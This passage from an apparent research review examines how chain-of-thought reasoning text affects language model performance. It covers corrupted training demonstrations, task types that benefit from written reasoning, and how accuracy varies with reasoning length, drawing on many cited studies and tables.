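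The incorrect version may not have removed the useful facts either. By the paper's measure, models trained on wrong facts still quoted the right fact for 57% to 75% of the questions about overlapping events. They never did so on the simple stories, so that comparison is cleaner. Compared with correct reasoning, incorrect reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen's score on those stories and lowered Llama's by eight points.

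Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of reasoning text. DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning was the best training material for most of their models, but the raters found it the hardest to follow. Text can therefore be useful for training without being easy to read, though text that is hard to follow may still be meaningful.

### Wrong numbers and broken order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how different kinds of damage to long reasoning examples affect a model trained on them. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 correct solutions written by a reasoning model, and compared the results with finetuning on altered versions of those solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

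| Finetuning text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| Phrases like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other problems | 52.0% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

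Li and colleagues found that training on reasoning with random digits or wrong answers lowered scores by only a few points, while shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and its content hardly does. Differences of a few points mean little, since removing 20% of the "wait" phrases did more harm than removing half of them, but the gap between randomizing digits and shuffling steps is much larger.

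Qwen2.5-32B could already do arithmetic, and random digits gave it no consistent wrong method to learn. After finetuning, it may have written long solutions in the new style with correct numbers, much as models wrote sound reasoning after invalid demonstrations. Li and colleagues don't report how often its numbers were right, so the contrast doesn't show that the model can reason with wrong ones. When every digit in the training examples was random, the model had no sound examples left to imitate, and accuracy collapsed.

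*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024), an earlier study, supports this reading. Its finetuned models tolerated a lot of noise added to finished reasoning, as Li and colleagues' random digits were, but tolerated errors that carried through to later steps much less well. An isolated error leaves the rest of the method visible, while one that spreads makes the whole solution consistently wrong.

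The meaning of reasoning text also depends on the order of its steps. "Alternatively" makes sense only after a first attempt, yet the model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its replies with a phrase like that. Replacing steps with ones from other problems most resembles Valmeekam and colleagues' swap, but it had the opposite effect. The model trained with all steps replaced did 12 points worse than the model without finetuning, even though each training example still ended with a correct worked solution.

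Solutions with wrong answers are only mildly corrupted, since many of their steps may be right. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong answers often taught other models more than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this partly to their correct steps and partly to their style, which is closer to the learning model's own. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) makes the steps, the answer, or both wrong in 10% to 100% of the training examples, which can separate the effects of wrong steps from those of wrong answers. It places the error in the first or last equation.

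### Why an unrelated log might help

The 73-point gain from swapped logs on the maze task still needs an explanation. One possible explanation is extra computation, since a log, like a row of dots, gives the model extra positions before its first move, in this case thousands of them.

The model may also learn how coordinates work, which it needs for any path, by learning to predict logs about other mazes. In every log, a new cell is next to the last one closed, the step count rises by one, and the estimate matches the distance to the goal. A model trained only on paths has far fewer tokens from which to learn how coordinates work.

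A third possible explanation is regularisation, meaning anything that discourages a model from memorising its training examples. The maze models trained on each maze about four times, while the maths models trained on new problems throughout. If swapped text helps mainly by making memorisation harder, it should help in mazes but not in maths, which is what happened. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and Valmeekam and colleagues don't report whether the paths-only model had memorised its training mazes.

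A learned format seems less likely to explain the maze gain. In pretrained models, a phrase can cue the model to reason. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning in one model's training data, and that editing the data changed which phrases triggered reasoning. But a model trained only on mazes has no other style of answering that a cue could trigger. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest instead that the tokens act like an addition to the prompt that brings a problem closer to the training data, though they call this speculative.

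A few further training runs on the same mazes would help to separate these explanations:

| Training text | What a large gain over paths alone would suggest |
|---|---|
| Filler as long as a log, then the path | Extra positions are enough |
| One fixed log before every path | Extra positions are enough, with almost nothing to learn from the log |
| The path, then a swapped log | Learning to predict logs helps, even without extra positions before the path |
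| Paths only, with new mazes throughout | The original paths-only model had memorised its mazes |

Valmeekam and colleagues don't report any of these runs. If the model trained with filler failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because Pfau and colleagues' models couldn't learn to use filler dots from the final answer alone. The third run avoids this problem because it keeps the training signal and removes the token positions.

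The existing swapped models could be tested without new training. An experimenter could replace the log a model has just written with one it wrote for a different maze, then let the model give the path. If accuracy stayed at 83%, the log's content wouldn't matter to that model. If accuracy fell, the log would be carrying information about the maze that the checker can't detect. Until someone runs such tests, the maze result is a weak basis for general claims about reasoning text, including the argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati et al., 2025) against calling such tokens thoughts.

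## Which tasks gain from written reasoning

Training on irrelevant text helped with mazes but not with school maths, so text may help in different ways on different tasks. The content and computation explanations predict different patterns of gains, which researchers can check by comparing written reasoning with direct answers on many tasks.

| If the text helps mainly as... | Gains should be largest on... | Gains should be small on... |
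|---|---|---|
| A record of results | Work with many dependent steps | Questions that take one step |
| Extra positions | Work that splits into parallel parts, where filler should help too | Long chains of dependent steps |
| Relevant statements | Questions where a related fact makes the answer easier to predict | Questions on which the model has nothing true and relevant to write |
| A cue to be careful | Almost everything | Tasks the model already handles carefully |

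These comparisons are only suggestive, because the tasks differ in other ways. Maths problems usually ask for a number, while commonsense questions are usually multiple choice. Suppose reasoning raises the share of problems a model can solve from 40% to 80%, and the model guesses on the rest. If the answers are open-ended, accuracy rises by 40 points. If each question has four options, accuracy rises from 55% to 85%, a gain of 30 points. Maths probably also has more worked solutions in the training data than most subjects.

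### Maths, logic and everything else

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences. They found 110 that compared written reasoning with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

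They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Less formal reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Some individual effects are larger than the averages in the last three rows. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on short murder mysteries, which require combining clues about motive, means and opportunity, rose from 70.8% to 87.6%. Reasoning also lowered some scores, including Llama 3.1 8B's on CommonsenseQA, which fell from 74.9% to 68.5%.

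In the best-known result, Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would identify the MMLU exam questions where reasoning helped. They found that an equals sign in either the question or the model's reply worked as well as a trained classifier. They report that questions with an equals sign in either place account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU.

That figure is near the top of the range, which ran from 10% to 100% across the 14 models, with a median of about 62%. Llama 3.1 70B, the model at 94%, gained only 1.9 points in total. The pattern is still strong, since only about a tenth of the questions had an equals sign. On the harder MMLU-Pro, where most models gained more, the median was about 89%. But the test partly sorts questions by how the model answered them, so it can't fully predict which questions will benefit from written reasoning.

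### Making a plan and carrying it out

Solving a word problem involves working out what to calculate and then calculating it. Sprague and colleagues separated these steps by having models first write a plan as a small program. In one problem, Courtney's count of 48 people is 20% too high, so the plan might be "people = 48 / 1.2". The model then either answered immediately or worked through the program in writing. In another condition, a Python interpreter ran the program. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on a version with larger numbers.

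| Before the answer | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | GPT-4o mini, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.1 | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Program only | 19.6 | 39.3 | 17.4 |
| Program, then written steps | 78.7 | 92.0 | 51.5 |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 86.4 | 94.2 | 52.2 |
| Program run by Python | 80.3 | 90.5 | 70.4 |

For these models, a program alone gave at most a small part of the benefit. The programs were mostly sound, since running Llama's in Python gave the right answer about 80% of the time. A program also adds token positions, states the method in readable form, and resembles careful work, but it lacks the results of the steps. This is good evidence that models need a record of intermediate results on school maths, and it agrees with Wei and colleagues' early test, where writing only an equation had a weak effect.

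The plan mattered more on one set of logic puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0% when answering directly, 55.8% after writing only a formal plan, and 73.0% with ordinary reasoning. These puzzles have three possible answers, so the direct score was worse than guessing, and part of the improvement may have come from removing a bias towards a wrong answer.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

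Sprague and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason. Many newer models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, so researchers can compare results with it on and off without changing the model's weights.

Comparing a reasoning model with a separately trained chat model can mislead, because the two differ in much more than whether they reason. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) measured a trait called "warm restraint" in 11 models with reasoning on and off. No model got significantly worse with reasoning, three got better, and the average change was indistinguishable from zero. Large losses appeared only in comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models.

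Turning reasoning off doesn't always produce a direct answer, either. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the AIME 2024 maths problems with reasoning on and 24% with it off. Its replies still averaged 4,062 tokens with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on, so the 39-point difference is between more reasoning and less. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also judged, partly from a count of reflective words, that Qwen3-8B was reasoning implicitly in its "off" mode. It found no reflective words in the replies of an older model used as a control, and labelled that model "no reasoning". But the older model's replies to problems from the same competition were also far longer than a bare number, so it was probably writing out solutions too.

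On actuarial multiple-choice questions, *ActuBench* (2026) compared six pairs of models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised scores by about 3.5 points on average, at about two and a half times the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by two points. These results resemble the modest gains found on knowledge questions in 2024.

Recalling single facts is a clearer exception to the 2024 pattern. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 12 points on ordinary questions and 19 on reversed ones, which ask for the same fact in the other direction. These questions require no chain of steps. The paper concludes that reasoning mainly helps the model find a fact it has already stored, rather than producing more varied answers or letting the model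 derive the fact from others.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) studied the same effect in controlled experiments and found two causes. Part of the benefit came from added computation, regardless of the text's content. The rest came from writing down related facts, which made the right answer easier to retrieve. The paper also found that choosing reasoning without false statements improved accuracy. That fits the second cause, but a model may also write fewer false statements on questions it was already more likely to answer correctly.

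The exam questions in the 2024 tests may have hidden this effect, because the listed options already help the model recall the right answer. Newer models have also had much more training in how to use reasoning text.

On other tasks, reasoning changes little. In the character-level tests of *SyntaxBench* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with reasoning on or off on four tasks it could already do almost perfectly, while Qwen3.6-27B got worse at recognising palindromes. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources, some of which reported impossible statistics. In both modes, all four models rated those sources within 0.03 of sources with valid statistics. Reasoning affected other judgements more, and one of Qwen's scores moved by 0.14. Written steps seem well suited to checking a statistic, so the models may not have written the check.

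### Inferring a rule from examples

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of CoT* that written reasoning usually hurts performance when a model has to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new input. The prompt shows several inputs with their outputs, but no reasoning. For instance, it might show that 4, 9, 2 becomes 2, 9, 4 and that 8, 3, 5 becomes 5, 3, 8, then ask about 7, 1, 6. Across nine datasets and 16 models, direct answers beat written reasoning by 5.1 points on average. The largest relative losses were on puzzles made of symbols and grids.

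Reasoning may lower accuracy because it separates the examples from the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer, so the extra tokens did not help. But on two datasets, the models did better after reciting than after reasoning, even when the recitation was longer, so something in the reasoning itself must have hurt. Moving the reasoning in front of the examples recovered much of the lost accuracy, though answering directly still worked better.

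The models often stated the wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, where the task is to translate commands in an invented language, they got both steps right in only 5.3% of cases when tested on finding the rule and then applying it. Their accuracy with ordinary reasoning was 16.7%, so many correct answers must have followed a wrong rule. In most of those cases, the model also answered correctly without reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an implicit grasp of the pattern often leads to the right answer even when the stated rule is wrong. The overlap with direct answers suggests this, but it can't show what the model was using while it reasoned.

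Longer reasoning didn't clearly solve the problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, compared with 26.5% for direct answers from DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Two other reasoning models did worse than V3, but they are separate models, so their scores are weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and current reasoning models do far better on ARC, one of the grid datasets. The loss may therefore come more from those models' limited ability to put a rule into words than from a permanent feature of such tasks.

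### Linking facts that never appeared together

A model may also need written steps because of gaps in its training data. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" A page about France names Paris as the capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages directly connect France's capital with a climate. If the model first writes "Paris", it can use two connections that appear often in its training data.

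The same idea applies to probabilities. Suppose some training texts link snow to late trains, and others link late trains to missed meetings, but none mentions both snow and meetings:

- When it snows, the train is late 90% of the time.
- When the train is late, people miss the meeting 80% of the time.
- When the train is on time, they miss it 20% of the time.

Suppose snow affects meetings only through trains. When it snows, the train is late 90% of the time, and a person misses the meeting 80% of the time if the train is late and 20% if it is on time. The chance of missing a meeting when it snows is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A model asked for this chance directly has no examples that link snow to meetings, so it tends to give the overall rate of missed meetings, which might be 50%. If it first writes whether the train was late, it writes "late" nine times in ten and predicts 80%,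 and otherwise writes "on time" and predicts 20%. Its average prediction over many attempts is 74%.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, going through the middle step reduces this kind of error. They also trained small transformers on networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed only variables close together in the network, and certain pairs never appeared together. The models estimated the relationships between these pairs much better when they first wrote values for the variables in between. Their estimates were almost as good when they chose those variables themselves as when the experimenters chose them. But a single chain gives either 80% or 20% in the example above, and in the experiment, one or two chains did worse than a direct estimate. The advantage appeared when the experimenters averaged more than three chains.

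As a control, the models wrote the same number of irrelevant variables, which kept the format and number of positions the same. Accuracy was no better than with direct estimates, so reasoning needed relevant content to help on this task. Reasoning also helped little when the training examples showed nearly all the variables at once. Direct estimates were already almost perfect for pairs that had often appeared together.

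A short chain of reasoning can provide this benefit. A ten-layer model probably has enough layers to combine two facts, but its training never taught it to combine those two directly. However, the networks are much simpler than ordinary text, and the account doesn't predict every result. In Sprague and colleagues' tests on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, models averaged 62.4% with reasoning and 63.5% without.

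### Where the predictions overlap

If text serves as a record, it should produce large gains on maths, but those gains could have other causes. Relevant statements would also help with maths, and so would a cue to be careful, if models learned from worked solutions to take care mainly in maths. The program test is stronger evidence because it supplies a method and a cue without the results.

If written reasoning worked as a general cue to be careful, it should have helped on a wider range of tasks than it did in 2024, when the average gain outside maths, logic and symbolic tasks was less than one point. The newer gains in recalling facts fit this explanation better, but they would also be expected if the model benefited from extra token positions or from writing down related facts.

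The evidence on whether extra token positions help is mixed. Filler tokens help some models with short calculations. Written reasoning helps with these too, but its benefit could come from recording intermediate results or from the extra positions. Recalling a single fact is a better test because there is no intermediate result to record, and part of the gain in recall didn't depend on the tokens' content. Extra positions might also help with inferring rules, since a model could try many rules in parallel, but recitation made rule inference worse. The distance recitation put between the examples and the answer may have outweighed any benefit.

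A cleaner comparison would use two tasks with the same number of lookups and the same kind of answer. One could be adding the atomic numbers of eight elements, where all eight lookups can happen in parallel. The other could be a chain of eight lookups, where each result determines the next. A record should help more with the chain, filler should help more with the sum, and a general cue should help about equally with both.

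### Tasks that join and leave the list

How much a task gains from reasoning also depends on the model. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B scored 6.9% directly and 29.6% with reasoning, a gain of 23 points. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4%, a gain of 67, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 62.2% to 96.1%, a gain of 34. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less room to improve because it already solved most of the problems directly, while Llama 2 7B still failed most of them with written steps. Memorised answers may explain some of the rise in direct accuracy across models, since these problems have been public for years.

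Gemini 3 Flash has little left to gain from written reasoning on four-digit multiplication, since it almost always answered correctly without reasoning in Baherwani and colleagues' tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, reasoning has become more useful. In 2024, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 25%, the rate for guessing, whether it reasoned or not. In Chen and colleagues' later tests on the hardest subset, DeepSeek-V3.1 did far better with its reasoning than without it.

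When a study finds that reasoning doesn't help on a task, the task may be too easy or too hard for the model, or the model may not have learned what to write. Problems of a fixed size can permanently stop benefiting from written reasoning once a model can solve them in one pass. A task like composing permutations probably won't, because a long enough list of permutations will still require written steps.

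## How accuracy changes with the length of reasoning

If reasoning text helps mainly by adding computation, a model should be more accurate when it writes more, even if the extra text adds nothing to the argument. Researchers have tested this by changing how much models write and by comparing the short and long solutions that models produce on their own.

### Longer demonstrations

In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to lengthen the worked solutions in demonstrations, then tested GPT-3.5 on eight datasets. Accuracy rose with the number of added steps, up to about six. Across two ways of preparing the demonstrations, the longer versions did better in 13 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was on GSM8K (school maths), from 65.8% to 78.8%. These results use whichever number of steps worked best on each dataset, so they probably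 overstate the gain. When GPT-4 instead shortened the demonstrations by merging neighbouring sentences, accuracy fell to about the level reached without any demonstrations.

Jin and colleagues say that the added steps contain no new information about the task, but the steps show the model useful things to write, such as an equation or a check of the answer. In a puzzle about people flipping a coin, the longer demonstration states which side is up after each person's turn. A model that copies this writes down intermediate results it might otherwise have left out, so its longer reasoning also has more content.

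They also conclude that length matters more than correctness, because one wrong step per demonstration did little harm in arithmetic. Their example of a wrong step is "10 + 8 = 48", and the next sentence gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. In the coin puzzles, however, errors often disrupted the whole chain of reasoning.

### Making a model continue

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) lengthened the model's own reasoning in *s1*. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 examples of reasoning written by a Gemini model. Whenever the finetuned model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the ending and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" is added, it rereads the word and finds three.

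On the AIME 2024 maths competition, this raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the stop too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, blocking the stop twice in each case. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the software did | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition maths) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) |
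|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Blocked the stop, added no word | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Added "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Forcing the model to continue without adding a word didn't help on any of the three benchmarks and lowered accuracy on two. Adding words that express doubt or introduce another approach did slightly better, which suggests that how the model uses the extra tokens matters. But the differences are small. The advantage of "Wait" on AIME is one problem, and the two-point gain on GPQA is four questions out of 198.

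Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, similarly prompted medium-sized models to keep thinking. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. They argue that even the early gains often came from more varied answers rather than better reasoning. For example, if most of a model's attempts give the same wrong answer, varying the attempts more will produce some right ones by chance. They got more consistent gains by using the same number of tokens for several separate attempts and taking the most common answer.

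### Why long attempts are wrong more often

Muennighoff and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with higher accuracy when they forced the model to extend it, but not when they selected attempts by the length the model wrote unprompted. For the selection, they sampled answers from the same model until the reasoning fitted under a limit, which ranged from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy tended to fall as the limit rose.

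The likely reason is that models write more on harder questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, however much it writes. It usually writes more on the hard ones.

| Questions | Short attempts correct | Long attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Hard | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

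Length has no effect on accuracy for either kind of question, even though long attempts are 30 points less accurate overall. Cutting the model's reasoning short wouldn't change its accuracy, though someone who saw only the bottom row might expect it to rise.

Comparing attempts at the same question removes this problem but leaves a similar one. A model that chooses a good method immediately may finish quickly, while one that makes an early mistake may reach a contradiction and try something else. The mistake then causes both the extra length and the wrong answer. In one question that Muennighoff and colleagues examined, the short attempt used the right approach from the start, while the long one backtracked repeatedly.

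Results from other models fit this pattern. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several attempts at each question. On maths benchmarks, choosing the shortest attempt raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points over choosing one at random. Across all its benchmarks, choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that incorrect responses were much longer than correct ones. Length may therefore be a good basis for choosing between answers, with shorter ones preferred, even if making a model write less wouldn't improve its reasoning.

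### An optimal number of steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning up to an optimum and then falls. For each model, they collected 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard maths problems. The best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and four for one with 72 billion. For the smaller model, the best length tended to be longer on problems that were harder for it (a correlation of 0.57).

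These results don't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty in solving the problem. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones, but some of the longest may be attempts that had already gone wrong. Choosing the best length after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap.

A second experiment avoids most of this by training small GPT-2 models on sums with solutions of set lengths. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 needs six additions, which a solution can do in six steps of one addition or two steps of three. Both versions are correct, so a long solution isn't a sign that the model has made a mistake.

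On sums with 24 additions, the model was right 96% of the time with five steps, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24. Wu and colleagues explain the optimum with a simple formula for the accuracy of a solution with *N* steps:

accuracy = *α* × [(1 − *σ*) × (1 − *E*)]ᴺ

Here *σ* is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, *E* is the chance of then getting its answer wrong, and *α* is a constant. Splitting the problem into more steps makes each step easier, which lowers *E*, but each added step is another chance to make a mistake. If any error makes the final answer wrong, an error rate of 1.6% per step reduces accuracy to 68% over 24 steps.

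GPT-2 models with more layers did best with fewer steps, as one would expect if written steps perform computation that doesn't fit into one forward pass. When Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, the model moved towards the five-step solutions. But changing the number of steps also changes the content of each step, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of an extra written result from that of an extra pass.

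*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared prompts that produce reasoning of different lengths and found that length predicted accuracy better than the way the model had shortened its reasoning. For each question, the model succeeded only if its reasoning exceeded a minimum length. That minimum could be the length needed to write down the results the model has to record, in which case longer reasoning would add little.

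### Tasks where more reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they write more. In one task, the researchers told the model that you have an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits you have. The correct answer is always two.

The experimenters varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they set a budget in the prompt, with instructions such as "think harder" and a maximum number of tokens. Second, they took five ordinary responses to each question and ranked them by length. Setting a budget gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenters choose it without regard to how an attempt is going.

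On the counting task, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% both when ordinary responses were ranked by length and when reasoning budgets were set, so longer reasoning seems to have hurt its accuracy. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the ranking of ordinary responses, but there was no such fall with set budgets. Trouble with a problem may therefore have led to its longer responses.

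The same doubt applies to logic puzzles about matching people with their properties. Accuracy fell with length more consistently across models when they chose how long to reason than when they had a set budget. Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more without a set budget. But they also found that in the longest responses, models often tested many hypotheses while trying to resolve contradictions, which a model might do after an earlier mistake.

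When longer reasoning lowers accuracy, its content seems to be responsible. In the counting task, models kept returning to the irrelevant statements, sometimes after considering the simple answer. In a task that involved predicting students' grades from facts about their lives, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. Most of this shift disappeared when the prompt included examples of other students with their grades, even at the same reasoning budgets. If length alone had caused the shift, the examples shouldn't have reduced it.

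Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose such failures, and they found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Some reasoning can also help a model even when further reasoning does not. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 20% to 41% when it wrote about 480 reasoning tokens. The paper reports much less favorable results for lengthening the reasoning further.

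### The same plan with more or fewer tokens

Wang and Reid tried to remove the effect of struggling by comparing solutions that take the same approach. They sampled many solutions to each problem from each of 25 models, then paired a short solution with one that took the same approach but was at least 1.5 times as long. The models wrote both solutions, so neither was unnatural text supplied by an experimenter.

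In Qwen3-4B's unpaired samples, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.25), but this link almost disappeared when solutions shared the same plan. The table shows the difference in accuracy between longer and shorter solutions on MATH-500, in points, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive values mean the longer solutions were more accurate. A Qwen model judged which solutions shared a plan, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged this separately.

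| Models | Plans matched by Qwen | Plans matched by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The extra tokens made almost no difference for most reasoning models. The exception is DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a group of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. The group gained overall, but two of the five models showed no significant gain individually. Models that other developers trained from the same base with a similar recipe showed no gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the effect to something particular to DeepSeek's released weights.

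In tests of about 13 models on GSM8K, longer solutions helped some models without reasoning training. Mistral 7B gained 7.9 points, and Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning turned off gained 4.6.

Another language model labelled what the extra tokens in each longer solution did, without being told which solution was correct. Restating or elaborating on earlier steps was no more common when the longer solution was correct than when it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer solution was correct, both for R1-Distill and for the independently trained reasoning models. Substituting an answer back into the problem was also more common in R1-Distill's correct longer solutions. This suggests that checking helps, though a successful check may also be easier to write when the solution is already right.

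The result depends on how well the judges matched the plans. On MATH-500, a program could not check the matches, so the two language models were the only judges. Their matches lead to the same conclusion about reasoning models but to different conclusions about models without reasoning training. For those models, Claude's matches imply that longer solutions are less accurate.

Requiring solutions to follow the same plan may also exclude some real benefits of length. A model might use extra tokens to abandon a bad method and find a better one, as "Wait" sometimes prompts it to do. The resulting solution no longer follows the same plan as a short one, so the comparison may leave it out.

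### Rewriting the same reasoning

Wang and Reid also had language models rewrite reasoning in concise and wordy forms. In one problem, someone has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise version is little more than "6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9, 9 × 2", while the wordy version describes each step in a sentence. Wang and Reid replaced the numbers in the reasoning with placeholders, left those in the question visible, and asked for the answer immediately.

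They tested four models on eight benchmarks, giving 32 combinations. Two validators, a program and a language model, checked that each rewrite kept the original reasoning. The wordy version did better in 25 combinations according to at least one validator, usually by 1 to 4 points when the language model did the checking. This count is generous because it requires only one validator to show a gain, and many of the differences could be due to chance. Of the 20 combinations that both validators could check, they agreed on a gain in 12.

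The size of the gain depended heavily on the validator. On GSM8K, the four models gained 2.1 to 6.9 points from wordy text when the program validated it, but the change ranged from −1.9 to +2.7 points when the language model did. The program rejected many wordy rewrites, while the language model accepted them more readily than concise ones, so the two selected different sets of texts. Some results also differed sharply between similar models. On coin puzzles, wordy text raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 points and lowered the related Qwen3-30B's by 21.

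The rewritten texts were also unlike what the models would have written. In a pilot, Wang and Reid checked 335 wordy rewrites against the tested model's next-token predictions, and the first token failed this check every time.

In a harsher version of the test, Wang and Reid replaced every number with a placeholder and sampled the answers at random. The advantage of wordy text grew to a median of 3.24 times its original size across four maths benchmarks. On one of them, Qwen3-4B's gain rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. But hiding the numbers removes more from the concise version. "6 + 8 = 14" becomes "# + # = #", while the wordy version still describes buying toys and giving some away. The two versions no longer have the same content, so the larger gap can't be due to length alone. They treat the size of this effect as a stress-test result, not a realistic estimate.

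### Padding the short version

A separate experiment tested length more directly. A language model rewrote correct GSM8K solutions at four lengths, with averages ranging from 19 to 285 words. The experimenters left the numbers visible but removed the last step. They also padded the shortest version with fluent but irrelevant text.

Reasoning of 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer, depending on the model. The longest version added another 2 to 33 points over the shortest. The table compares the padded text (about 119 words) with the shortest version and with reasoning of similar length (about 139 words).

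| Model | Gain from padding the shortest version | Advantage of reasoning over padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding did little for five of the six models and gave Mistral a modest gain. Given Mistral's result, Wang and Reid's claim that padding of equal length recovers none of the benefit of wordy text is slightly too strong. They meant the padding to match the longest version of the reasoning, but it was less than half as long. The 139-word version is the fairer comparison, and it beat padding in every model.

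Two other results suggest that much of a long solution is unnecessary. When the experimenters compressed a model's own 300-word reasoning to about 27 words, accuracy did not measurably fall. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, two of the four models tested did worse with the longest version of the reasoning than with the shortest. Correctness mattered more than length, since replacing one right step with a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points.

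### What length can show about computation

The rewriting and padding experiments can test only the effects of content and of extra room for parallel computation, not of extra serial computation. Text supplied by an experimenter, like dots, adds no serial steps.

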